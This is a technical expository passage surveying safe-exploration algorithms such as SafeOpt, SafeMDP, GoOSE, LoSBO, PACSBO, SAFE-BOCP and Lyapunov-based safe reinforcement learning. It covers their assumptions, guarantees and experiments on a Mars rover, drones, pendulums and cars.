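*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses these bounds in an algorithm called SafeOpt. It applies to problems without dynamics, in which the agent may try any option at any time. One of the paper's examples is choosing electrical stimulation settings for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting can be painful but doesn't restrict which setting comes next. The agent looks for the best option in a finite list, and every option it tries must score above a threshold.

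In each round, SafeOpt computes a confidence interval for every option and intersects it with the intervals from earlier rounds, so an option that was once certified stays certified. It then enlarges the safe set with the radius rule and picks out two kinds of safe option that are worth measuring:

- A potential maximiser has an upper bound at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set, so it could still be the best option.
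- An expander has an upper bound high enough that, if the true value were that good, it would certify at least one new option.

In the example above, a multiplier of 4 gives an upper bound of 1.7. Only states within 0.1 of this one can be certified from it now, but a very good result would extend that distance to 1.7, so the state is an expander if any uncertified state lies between those distances. SafeOpt measures the maximiser or expander with the widest interval.

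Sui and colleagues show why expanders matter by comparing SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the safe option with the highest upper bound. In tests on 100 random functions, the simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it did not test poor options at the edge of the safe set, even though better options lay beyond it.

SafeOpt's theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every option tried is safe and the agent eventually comes within ε of the best reachable value. An option is reachable if a chain of certified options leads to it from the seed. If the best option lies beyond an unsafe region, neither SafeOpt nor any other algorithm that relies only on L and measurements inside the safe set will find it.

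In tests on recorded film ratings, SafeOpt rarely recommended a film that the user had rated below the safety threshold. For one user, it started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had given five stars, and recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all rated above the threshold. An optimiser without the safety check went below the threshold with its fourth film, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*. Results were similar on recorded muscle responses from injured rats, which covered 126 electrode configurations.

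SafeOpt uses one function for both performance and safety. This suits film ratings better than machines, because a robot controller can follow its path closely and still require more force than the motors can deliver. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore gave each safety constraint its own function and confidence interval, and used the method to tune the flight controller of a real quadrotor.

### SafeMDP, where the agent has to travel

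A rover can't jump to a safe square on the other side of a crater. SafeMDP, the algorithm in the rover paper by Turchetta and colleagues, adds travel to SafeOpt. It keeps a set of states that the agent may visit, and a new state has to pass three tests to join:

- It is safe, because the radius rule certifies it from a state already in the set.
- It is reachable, because one action leads to it from the set.
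- It is returnable, because some path leads from it back to the set through certified states only.

To find the returnable states, the algorithm works backwards from the current set. It adds every certified state with an action that leads into the set, then repeats this with the enlarged set until there are no more states to add. Because each action has a single known result, this simple search doesn't need Moldovan and Abbeel's linear programs.

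Safety can also depend on the direction of travel, so SafeMDP adds a state for each action. Going north from a given square then has its own safety margin. A step down over the crater's rim may satisfy the slope limit, but it fails the third test because no certified path leads back up.

The agent then picks the expander with the widest confidence interval, travels there by the shortest path through certified states, takes a measurement and updates the GP. It stops when no expander has an interval wider than ε. Each measurement provides a lot of information, but the agent may have to travel far between measurements. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2016) published with the paper, one reviewer worried that the robot might oscillate between distant ends of the map.

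### What the theorem promises

Under restrictive conditions, SafeMDP's theorem gives two guarantees. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state on the agent's path is safe for the whole run. With the same probability, after at most t* measurements the agent's set contains every state that anyone could certify as safe from the seed by learning g to within ε, and contains only states that could be certified with perfect measurements.

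The agent must know in advance where each action leads, and the same action from the same state must always lead to the same place. In the rover model, a move either takes the rover to the intended square or fails because the slope is too steep, so the wheels never slip sideways. The more recent *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) covers goal-driven exploration where the same action can lead to different states.

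The seed must contain a safe path from each of its states to every other. This is easy to satisfy, since a single safe state where the agent can stay put is enough. A seed made up of two landing sites would not qualify unless it also included safe paths between them in both directions.

The designer must know both L and B. The NeurIPS reviewer who raised the problem of oscillation also objected that L is rarely known in practice. Some safety functions have no finite L, because the margin jumps when a robot hits an obstacle or a joint limit. If L is set too high, the radius rule cannot bridge some gaps between safe areas, and exploration counts as complete under the theorem without reaching the areas beyond those gaps.

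Finally, t* is the smallest t for which

t / (β² γ) ≥ C N / ε²,

where N is the number of states that the agent could certify with perfect measurements and C depends only on the noise. N appears because of how the proof counts. While the safe set stays the same, a limited number of measurements narrows every expander's interval to ε. After that, either the set grows or exploration is finished. Each growth may add only one state, so in the worst case the agent pays this price N times.

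The bound t* is finite, which shows that exploration ends, but it is too large to indicate how long exploration takes. With 1,000 reachable states, ε = 0.1, a noise level of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the older formula for β gives a t* of more than a trillion measurements, even with γ held at 1, which is far too low.

### The rover experiment

On the 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and never attempted an unsafe move. A version without expanders, which chose the most uncertain safe move, was also safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations. A rover that moved at random attempted an unsafe move after some exploration. SafeMDP left out some safe moves near the crater because it would have needed more data to certify them.

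Turchetta and colleagues gave the GP a length scale of 14.5 metres, a prior standard deviation of 10 metres for heights and a measurement noise of 7.5 centimetres. They let the rover climb at most 25°, or 0.47 metres per one-metre step, leaving a margin below its real limit of 30°. Before any measurement, these settings give the height difference between neighbouring squares a standard deviation of about 0.89 metres. The GP therefore treats unexplored ground as probably too steep, and certifies a step it predicts to be level only once nearby measurements have reduced this standard deviation enough.

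How small the standard deviation must be depends on β, and the experiment's choice of β departs from the theorem. The rover used a multiplier of √2, or about 1.4. With that multiplier, a level step needs a standard deviation below 0.33 metres, whereas a multiplier of 5 would require one below 0.09 metres. If the GP described the terrain exactly, a true value would fall more than 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and so below the bound, about 8% of the time. The rover also certified moves directly from the GP's lower bounds and used L only to find expanders.

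The experiment supports the design of the algorithm, especially the expanders and the check for a way back, but it does not test the theorem. The result also depends on hand tuning. Turchetta and colleagues write that they had to tune the GP's settings to get both safety and satisfactory exploration on a one-metre grid, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked how sensitive safety was to those settings, since nobody knows the heights beforehand. This is a serious problem because the method is meant to avoid even a first mistake, and tuning it by trial and error on the real terrain could cause one.

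### Expanding only where it helps

SafeMDP maps the whole safe region even if the rover only needs to reach one rock. SafeOpt also takes many measurements at the edge of its safe set, including parts that don't help locate the best option. This waste is greater in two dimensions, where a region has a long border instead of two endpoints.

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addressed this with GoOSE (Goal-Oriented Safe Exploration), an add-on for an existing algorithm that does not account for safety. That algorithm proposes an option, and GoOSE checks it against two sets. The pessimistic set contains every option that the lower bounds certify as safe to evaluate, reach and return from. The optimistic set contains every option that could still be safe if g were as high as its upper bounds allow.

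If the proposal is in the pessimistic set, the agent carries it out. If it is only in the optimistic set, GoOSE gathers evidence about it. It ranks the uncertain states by how useful they would be for reaching the proposal, for example by the estimated length of a route through them. It then finds the highest-ranked states that a safe measurement could help to certify, and measures the most uncertain expander for them. GoOSE repeats this process until the proposal enters the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic one. If it drops out, the other algorithm has to propose something else.

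GoOSE also repeats the three tests after each measurement until they add nothing more to the safe set. In a corridor where each square's lower bound certifies the next, SafeMDP adds one square per round, whereas GoOSE adds the whole corridor at once.

GoOSE's safety guarantee and worst-case number of measurements have the same form as SafeMDP's, whatever the ranking. If every state has the same rank, GoOSE chooses its measurements as SafeMDP does. Its savings therefore depend on the ranking and appear only in experiments. In 64 route-finding tasks on 16 maps of Mars, with up to 150 ten-metre squares per side, GoOSE found a first safe path with 30.0% of SafeMDP's measurements and 37.8% of its computing time per iteration. An earlier goal-directed method called SEO needed 38.4% of SafeMDP's measurements but 518% of its time per iteration, and it cannot guarantee finding a path where one exists.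 SEO required far less travel, however, at 0.7% of SafeMDP's compared with 12.7% for GoOSE.

These experiments also depart from the theory. Turchetta and colleagues fixed the multiplier at 3 and left out L, which is hard to estimate for an unknown function. They fitted the GP's settings to 1,000 noisy measurements from each map, which a real mission might get from satellite images. This is more realistic than tuning by hand, but the rover then starts with a rough survey of the whole area.

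### Replacing the Gaussian process

GoOSE reduces the number of measurements, but each update of a GP still takes longer as the data accumulate. Murali and colleagues removed the GP altogether. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps the three tests and the expanders but predicts g(x) with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed distance λ of x. (This λ is a distance and has nothing to do with the noise term in the GP formulas.)

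Since the number of states is finite, the algorithm can store a few running sums for each one. A new measurement changes the sums only for states within λ, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of measurements. But the algorithm must hold every state in memory, and a measurement provides no direct information about states further away than λ.

The error bound also changes. If n measurements lie within λ of a state and all count equally, the estimate is off by at most

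Lλ + R (√(n + 1)/n) √(2 ln((2S/δ) √(n + 1))),

where S is the number of states. The first term is there because the average includes neighbours whose true values may differ by up to Lλ, and it never shrinks. The second covers noise and shrinks roughly as 1/√n. In the tests on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, L was 0.08, λ was 1, R was 0.04 and δ was 0.05. The bound is then 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it can never go below 0.08.

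B and γ do not appear, so the designer has to supply only L and the noise level. Murali and colleagues consider this a milder assumption because L is easier to estimate from data. L is at least easier to interpret, since an engineer can reason about degrees of slope per metre but has no similar intuition for an RKHS norm. However, the algorithm relies on L more heavily, because L sets both the width of the confidence interval and the certified radius. A value that is too low makes the interval too narrow and the radius too large. The older objection about obstacles and joint limits still applies, and so does the requirement that every action have a known, fixed result.

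The safety guarantee is as strong as SafeMDP's, and unlike SafeMDP, the method also guarantees something about reward. After exploring, the agent follows a policy whose total discounted reward is within 2w/(1 − discount factor) of the best achievable inside the safe region, where w is the accuracy at which exploration stops and must exceed Lλ. With the test settings and a discount factor of 0.99, this permits a shortfall of more than 16. If the reward per step is at most 1, the total is at most 100, so the guarantee is loose but still meaningful.

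The worst-case length of exploration still grows with the number of states, S. It is S times the number of measurements needed per state, times the longest distance between two safe states. For the small grid and an accuracy of 0.1, this comes to about 1.5 million moves. In practice, a measurement also gives information about neighbouring states, so exploration should finish sooner.

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP, a GP method that explores first and then collects reward. On a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, a sixth of it unsafe, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds and SNO-MDP in 10.73 seconds. CoLSafe-MDP entered no unsafe states, while SNO-MDP entered one. However, CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations to expand its safe set. If each iteration requires driving across Mars, the extra energy used for driving may outweigh the computation saved.

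The claim that it certified nearly three times as many safe states is harder to accept. The reported counts are 1,979 and 674, but a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 squares, about 1,330 of them safe. The GP method also ran with a rule that stops expansion early, once the best route no longer leads towards the edge of the safe set, so its smaller safe set was partly by design.

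## Safety when the smoothness bound is wrong

The theorems for SafeOpt and SafeMDP hold only if the designer knows B, an upper bound on the safety function's RKHS norm, but designers seldom supply it in practice. SafeOpt is a form of safe Bayesian optimisation, which uses a GP to guide the search for the best safe option. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) write in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* that every application they know of skips bounding the norm.

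These applications use a fixed multiplier instead. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found values of 2, 3 and 4 in published work on robots. They list the Mars rover's multiplier as 2, although it was √2. Designers choose fixed values because the multiplier the proof requires is often so large that the agent can't explore. But the proof covers only a β calculated from a valid B, so the theorem doesn't apply to a fixed multiplier.

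### A test in one dimension

Fiedler and colleagues first measured how often a multiplier of 2 gives a wrong interval. They generated 100 random functions on the line from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each data set. They then checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction at every point on a fine grid. On average, a function left the interval at one or more points in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so some functions must have left the interval in most of their data sets while many others rarely did.

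This first result is a poor guide to safety, because the measurements covered only the range from 0 to 1. Far from the data, the GP predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the interval runs from −2 to 2, while a function with a norm of 10 can reach 10. A function that exceeds 2 there falls outside this interval in every data set, but SafeOpt would not sample there until it had measurements nearby.

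In the second test, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt itself. A point counted as safe if the function's value there exceeded a threshold slightly below the function's average. They gave SafeOpt the correct kernel and a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope. They ran each version 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 measurements per run. The last row of the table shows LoSBO, an alternative they propose.

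| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm understated as 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm overstated as 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
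| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Performance is measured on a scale where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's maximum.

With a multiplier of 2, SafeOpt made an unsafe query in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst of the 100 functions. With the norm understated as 2.5, it did so in 1,338. These are the paper's headline figures, and the averages are much lower. The average for the understated norm is below the 1% failure probability that Fiedler and colleagues had set. But the theorem guarantees a failure probability of at most 1% for each function separately, and a designer with one robot has only one function and cannot tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

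There were no violations with the true norm. That version calculates β from the measurements taken instead of the largest possible information gain, which makes β smaller but keeps the proof valid. β was still at least 10, five times the common choice of 2, because the norm is one of its terms.

### What success on robots shows

Fixed multipliers have worked on real machines, including quadrotors. Fiedler and colleagues accept that they can be a useful heuristic, and Menn and colleagues say the multipliers make exploration cautious and may work well in practice. However, Menn and colleagues also cite a study that tuned one parameter of a race car with safe Bayesian optimisation and reported some violations.

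Success on robots is consistent with the simulations, in which about 96% of runs with a multiplier of 2 had no violation. Fiedler and colleagues also chose the norm of 10 themselves. A robot's safety function may be smoother, in which case a multiplier of 2 could be close to the proved value. The hardware results show that the multiplier was large enough for those robots on those tasks, but they are weaker evidence about the next robot. Even 30 independent runs without a failure are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate of nearly 10%. If engineers found the multiplier by trial and error, those trials are also part of the method, and they had no safety guarantee.

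### Why nobody can supply the norm

The obvious remedy, calculating β properly, requires a value for B. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers cannot currently derive a reliable value from what they know about a machine.

For many kernels, the norm is a weighted sum over the function's frequencies, with the most weight on fast variation. The norm is well understood mathematically, but calculating it requires the frequency content of a function that nobody has measured yet. Engineers usually know things like the function's largest possible value or steepest slope, and neither limits the norm. Under the squared exponential kernel, for instance, a function with gentle slopes and a single kink has an infinite norm, because every function with a finite norm is perfectly smooth.

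The norm also depends on the kernel's length scale. When Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt the right norm but a length scale four times too long, safety violations returned. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 9.43% of runs on the worst function. One of these figures must be wrong, since the rate across all runs can't exceed the rate on the worst function, but both are far above 1%.

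Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that finite data in general give only an underestimate of a function's norm. The smallest norm that fits the data is easy to compute, but the true function may be rougher between the measured points. If every measurement so far is zero, the simplest fit is a flat line with a norm of zero, even if the true function dips deeply between two measurements.

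Wenzel and colleagues estimate the function's norm by adding the assumption that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. They measure the function on finer and finer grids, record the norm of the simplest fit each time, and extrapolate to the value at which it levels off. Their theory doesn't cover the squared exponential kernel, and the method needs noise-free measurements that are safe to take anywhere. An engineer can take such measurements when building a fast approximation of a controller that a computer can already evaluate, but a rover that needs safe exploration can't.

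Choosing a very large B as a precaution can make β so large that the agent can't certify any of the seed's neighbours as safe and never leaves the seed. This happened in 68% of runs when the norm was overstated by a factor of two, and in 30% even when it was exactly right.

The problem is still open for methods that rely on B. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), for example, handles more kinds of measurement noise but assumes the norm is known.

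### Relying on the Lipschitz constant alone

SafeOpt already requires a Lipschitz constant L, and Fiedler and colleagues propose relying on it for safety without using B. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs L and a limit E on the size of any measurement error. After measuring a margin y, it certifies every point within a distance of (y − E)/L. The rover's safe radius came from the same subtraction, applied to a noisy slope measurement. With y = 0.9, E = 0.1 and L = 1, the safe radius is 0.8. LoSBO still uses a GP to choose which safe point to measure next, but not to determine which points are safe. The designer can therefore set β and the length scale freely, even during a run.

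If L and E are valid, safety is certain rather than probable. Limiting the slope to L is also a weaker assumption than limiting the norm to B. With the squared exponential kernel, a norm of at most B implies a slope of at most B divided by the length scale, but a limit on the slope doesn't imply any limit on the norm.

In exchange, LoSBO loses SafeOpt's proof that the agent eventually finds the best reachable option. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some unusual functions, though they found none in their tests. LoSBO also can't average out noise by measuring repeatedly, as SafeOpt can, because it certifies each point from a single measurement and subtracts the full E every time. It therefore needs reasonably precise sensors. Strictly speaking, Gaussian noise violates the assumption that noise is bounded, because it has no upper limit.

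In the table, LoSBO had no violations, almost always started exploring and came closest to the maximum. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function, which a user would not have, so the comparison shows that LoSBO does well when L is right. If L were set at half its true value, the safe radius in the example would double from 0.8 to 1.6, and LoSBO would treat points between those distances as safe without justification.

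A user can't prove that L is right but can at least estimate it from physical knowledge, detailed simulations or sensitivity analysis. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that L is also unknown in practice and about as hard to estimate from data as the norm. They are right about estimating L from data, because the steepest slope between measured points is only a lower bound on L. Measuring more points could improve the estimate, but the user would first need to know that those points are safe.

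Menn and colleagues extended LoSBO to several safety constraints, each with its own L and noise limit, and used it to tune the steering controller of a real self-driving car. The car drove one lap of a test track with each setting. The algorithm improved the controller, and the car never left the track or violated any other constraint. In simulation, the algorithm did about as well as the version of SafeOpt for several constraints. This is the same kind of evidence as the hardware results for fixed multipliers, but here the engineers could state in advance what had to be true for the car to be safe.

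### Estimating the norm from data

A second fix keeps B but estimates it during exploration. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) do this in *PACSBO* ("probably approximately correct safe Bayesian optimization"). Their algorithm generates many random functions that match the measurements so far, up to noise, and vary freely elsewhere. Each function is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel, so its norm is easy to calculate. The algorithm averages these norms and adds a margin for sampling error, and B must be at least as large as the result. A neural network trained on artificial functions supplies a first estimate. In examples with a true norm of 1, the required value of B fell from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

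The guarantee assumes that the random functions have, on average, a norm at least as large as the true function's. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions that break this assumption, most easily when the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and the random weights are small. The 2024 paper proves a bound on the norm but not the safety of the whole algorithm.

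The 2025 paper adds the safety proof and replaces the average with a value near the top of the range. The algorithm sorts 1,000 random functions by norm, discards roughly the largest 80, and uses the largest remaining norm or the neural network's estimate, whichever is higher. The proof now assumes that the true function's norm behaves like another random draw from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. With the settings in the experiments and at 99% confidence, the theorem gives a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, that every query is safe. This allows a failure probability of up to about 11%, far more than the 1% that Fiedler and colleagues allowed.

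In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low only twice. But Tokmak and colleagues built the test functions from random sums of kernel copies, much like the functions used to produce the estimate, so the test gives little evidence about other kinds of functions. They also used the method in six simulated control tasks to adjust neural-network policies after the environment changed, and it made no unsafe queries. SafeOpt often failed with a low guess for the norm, for example by crashing a lunar lander, and with a high guess it mostly explored little or stopped early. The method also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials without a failure.

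A user can't check the new assumption, because there is only one true function and no distribution to compare it with. Tokmak and colleagues concede this and call their approach essentially Bayesian, so the guarantee depends on a prior belief about which functions are likely. The designer expresses that belief by choosing the range of the random weights, so part of the guess about B becomes a guess about that range. One of their own examples shows how such a belief can fail. A system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by 0.9999 at each step converges, while one that multiplies it by 1.0001 diverges. A tiny change in the parameter therefore causes a huge change in the reward, which is hard to predict from smooth measurements on the stable side.

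The data-driven estimate is still better than an arbitrary guess, because it can change when measurements show that the function is rougher than expected. It suits a designer who has no usable estimate of L and can tolerate an occasional failure.

### Accepting a set share of violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) drops all assumptions about the safety function. In exchange, its algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, allows a chosen share of unsafe trials. The algorithm uses online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows a model's intervals according to how often the model has recently been wrong.

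The algorithm keeps a score that rises by η(1 − a) after an unsafe trial and falls by ηa after a safe one, where η sets the speed of adjustment and a is a target somewhat below the permitted share of unsafe trials. The score determines the multiplier β, which is 0.67 at a score of 0.5 and 1.96 at a score of 0.95. At a score of 1 or above, β is infinite and the agent may use only its safe seed. Those trials are safe by assumption, so the score cannot exceed 1 + η(1 − a). Since every violation raises the score, this ceiling limits how many can occur in a given number of trials, however wrong the GP is.

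Suppose the designer allows 10% of 20 trials to be unsafe, with η = 2 and a starting score of 0. The formula then sets a to about 0.026. If the first trial is unsafe, the score rises to 1.95 and falls by only 0.05 per safe trial. The guarantee still holds, but the agent has to stay at its seed for the remaining 19 trials and learns almost nothing more.

The remaining assumptions are easier to check than the ones they replace. The agent needs a safe seed and must learn afterward whether each trial was safe. If that feedback is noisy, the designer also needs a bound on how often large errors occur, which can come from a sample of sensor readings. The share of violations then stays within the limit with a chosen probability rather than certainty.

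Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on an artificial problem. When SafeOpt had the correct kernel and a large enough norm, it made no unsafe queries and reached about 83% of the best value, while SAFE-BOCP, with a permitted violation rate of 10%, reached 84.5%. They then gave both algorithms a length scale three times too long. SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for a substantial part of a 50-trial run, while SAFE-BOCP stayed within its 30% limit and reached 97.5% of the best value. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) builds on the same rule for adjusting β.

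A 10% violation rate may be acceptable for film recommendations, which Zhang and colleagues also tested. But a rover could drive into the crater on a single unsafe trial, and it would then be unable to return to the seed, which is how the algorithm responds to unsafe trials.

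## Lyapunov functions and certified safe regions

In SafeMDP, the destination of each rover move is known in advance. A balancing machine is harder to protect because engineers know its motion only approximately, and because it can reach a state where it hasn't fallen yet but can no longer avoid falling.

An inverted pendulum is a rod hinged at its lower end that a motor has to keep upright. If the motor is just strong enough to hold the rod still at a tilt of 30°, a rod at rest at 40° will fall whatever the controller does, and so will a rod at 20° that is tipping outward fast enough. Safety therefore depends on both angle and speed. Control engineers look for a region of attraction, a set of states from which the system, under a given policy, always stays inside the set and converges to the goal state. They usually prove that a set has this property with a Lyapunov function.

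### A pendulum's energy

The idea is easiest to see in an ordinary hanging pendulum with friction and no motor. For a 1 kg weight on a light rod 1 metre long, the energy in joules is

E = ½ω² + 9.8 (1 − cos ψ),

where ψ is the angle from the lowest point and ω is the angular speed. The energy is zero when the pendulum hangs at rest and positive otherwise, and friction removes some of it whenever the pendulum moves. If someone releases the pendulum at rest at 90°, it starts with 9.8 joules. Since the energy can only fall, the pendulum never swings above 90° again, never moves faster than 4.4 metres per second, and finally comes to rest at the bottom. Nobody has to calculate a single swing to know this.

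A Lyapunov function v generalises energy. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step under the policy. Let f(x, a) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state x, and let the level set of c contain all states with v(x) ≤ c. If v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x) for every state in the level set except the goal, the level set is a region of attraction, because a path could leave it only by raising v. The condition concerns single steps, but the conclusion covers all future time. (Some algorithms for constrained MDPs use Lyapunov functions differently, to bound expected cost.)

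Energy doesn't work as a Lyapunov function for the inverted pendulum, because the pendulum's potential energy is highest at the goal. A good substitute is the total future cost of following the policy from x, provided that every state except the goal has a positive cost. This total falls with each step because it no longer includes that step's cost. Many reinforcement learners already estimate it, so the designer can use their estimate as a candidate for v without extra work.

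### Certifying a region with an uncertain model

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, apply this test to a machine whose motion is partly unknown. They write the next state as

f(x, a) = h(x, a) + g(x, a),

where h is a prior model that engineers derive from physics and g is its unknown error. A GP learns g from noisy measurements of where the machine actually went. The designer must supply h, a bound on the RKHS norm of g, Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, and a starting policy that stabilises the machine in some small region around the goal. The motion must be deterministic, and the agent must be able to observe the whole state. A policy designed from h can usually serve as the starting policy, since most models are accurate near the goal and get worse further away.

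Let μ(x, a) be the predicted next state and σ(x, a) its standard deviation, summed over the components of the state. If the model is well calibrated, the true next state lies within βσ of the prediction. With a Lipschitz constant L_v for v, the worst case for the next Lyapunov value is

U(x, a) = v(μ(x, a)) + L_v β σ(x, a).

The level set is a region of attraction if U(x, π(x)) < v(x) throughout. No computer can test infinitely many states one at a time, so Berkenkamp and colleagues test a grid in which every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point. To cover the states in between, they require a larger decrease at each grid point:

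U(x, π(x)) < v(x) − Lτ, where L = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. The formula for L adds up the possible changes over a distance τ. The policy's action changes by at most L_π τ, so the state and action together change by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and its Lyapunov value by at most L_v L_f(L_π + 1)τ. The last term covers the change in v(x), the Lyapunov value of the current state.

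For example, let L_v = L_f = 1, L_π = 2 and τ = 0.01. Then L is 4 and the margin Lτ is 0.04. Suppose the model predicts a next value of 0.40 with σ = 0.02 at a grid point where v(x) = 0.50.

- With β = 2, the worst case is 0.44. This is below 0.46, so the point passes.
- With β = 5, the worst case is 0.50 and the point fails.
- With β = 2 and a grid twice as coarse, the next value must be below 0.42, so the point fails.
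- With β = 2, the original grid and a policy whose Lipschitz constant is 10, L rises to 12. The next value must then be below 0.38, so the point fails again.

The last case matters for neural-network policies, whose Lipschitz bounds may be loose.

The algorithm certifies the largest level set in which every grid point passes. A single failing point stops the region from growing in any direction, because a level set cannot leave out just that point. SafeMDP, by contrast, can add safe squares one by one. If the chosen v has level sets of the wrong shape, much of the true region of attraction stays uncertified. The test always fails at the goal, because v is already zero there and cannot fall by Lτ. The algorithm therefore assumes, without testing, that the starting policy's small region is safe.

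### Trying new actions

An agent that only follows its policy learns little about other actions. Berkenkamp and colleagues let it try any action a in a certified state x if U(x, a) ≤ c, where c is the level of the certified region. The action may raise v, as long as the next state is still inside the region, where the current policy can bring the machine back. With c = 0.60, the agent in the example could try an action with a worst case of 0.58, even though that action might lead away from the goal. Returnability here means that the machine converges to the goal under the current policy.

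Among the permitted state-action pairs, the agent chooses the one with the widest confidence interval for the next Lyapunov value. It moves to that state under the current policy, tries the action, and updates the GP. As σ shrinks, more grid points pass the test, and the algorithm can find a policy with a larger certified region.

Theorem 4 of the paper makes three guarantees, which hold together for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ:

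- The certified level set always lies inside the true region of attraction of the current policy.
- No permitted exploratory action takes the machine out of that true region.
- After a finite number of measurements, the agent may try every state-action pair that an ideal explorer could certify from the same start if it could learn the next Lyapunov values to within ε. The agent never classes a pair as safe if perfect measurements could not certify it.

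The ideal explorer uses the same v and the same Lipschitz constants, so the region in the third guarantee may not be the largest that exists. The bound on the number of measurements has the same form as SafeMDP's, but with state-action pairs in place of states and an extra factor for the number of state dimensions. The exploration rule assumes that the agent can reach any state it selects inside the region, and Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that unreachable states limit exploration in practice.

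### The pendulum experiment

They tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, which has two state variables, angle and angular speed. The prior model had too small a mass and no friction, so the policy designed from it pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one. The learned policy also performed much better than the initial policy, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

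The program that produced this result departs from the theory in three ways. Like the applications of SafeOpt, it uses a fixed multiplier, β = 2. It also approximates the policy update, because finding the policy with the largest certifiable region is intractable. It uses gradient descent to reduce the estimated future cost plus a penalty on the Lyapunov condition, then certifies a region for the resulting policy. Finally, it has no guarantee that its exploration will eventually match the ideal explorer's.

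The approximate update in the practical version preserves the safety guarantees, because the agent collects data only inside a certified region and can return to the previous policy if the region shrinks. The fixed multiplier does not preserve them, although Berkenkamp and colleagues write that the practical version keeps its guarantees. They say that β = 2 makes a decrease in the Lyapunov function likely at each state separately, but the proof needs a decrease at all states of the level set at once.

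The other obstacle is the size of the grid, because the number of points multiplies with every added state dimension. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a fine grid only where the test needs one, and formal verifiers for neural networks do something similar.

### Neural Lyapunov functions and verifiers

If the dynamics are known, an engineer can train a neural network to be the Lyapunov function. Training penalises the network at sampled states where it breaks the Lyapunov conditions, but the conditions could still fail between samples. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) therefore alternates training with verification. A verifier searches the whole region for counterexamples, and the learner adds them to its data and trains again, until the verifier proves that none remain.

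*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one leading verifier checks infinitely many states. Let F(x) = v(x) − v(f(x, π(x))) be the amount by which v falls in one step. For a box of states, the verifier calculates a linear function that lies below F throughout the box. If this function's smallest value in the box is positive, v falls everywhere in the box. If it isn't, the verifier splits the box and tries again on the parts, where its bounds are tighter. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

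The function F(x) = 0.1 + x − x² on the interval from 0 to 1 shows why linear bounds help. Bounding each term separately gives F ≥ 0.1 + 0 − 1 = −0.9, which is too weak to prove that F is positive. Repeatedly halving the interval and bounding each piece this way proves it with six pieces. But x² is never larger than x on this interval, so replacing x² with the linear bound x gives F ≥ 0.1 without splitting the interval.

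Boxes can stay large where v falls steeply, which saves work compared with an even grid. Near the goal, the decrease in v shrinks to zero, so the verifier needs very small boxes or a tolerance. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) changes the splitting rule to concentrate splits in this area. It finds the largest certified level set by bisection, testing a level and then moving halfway up or down.

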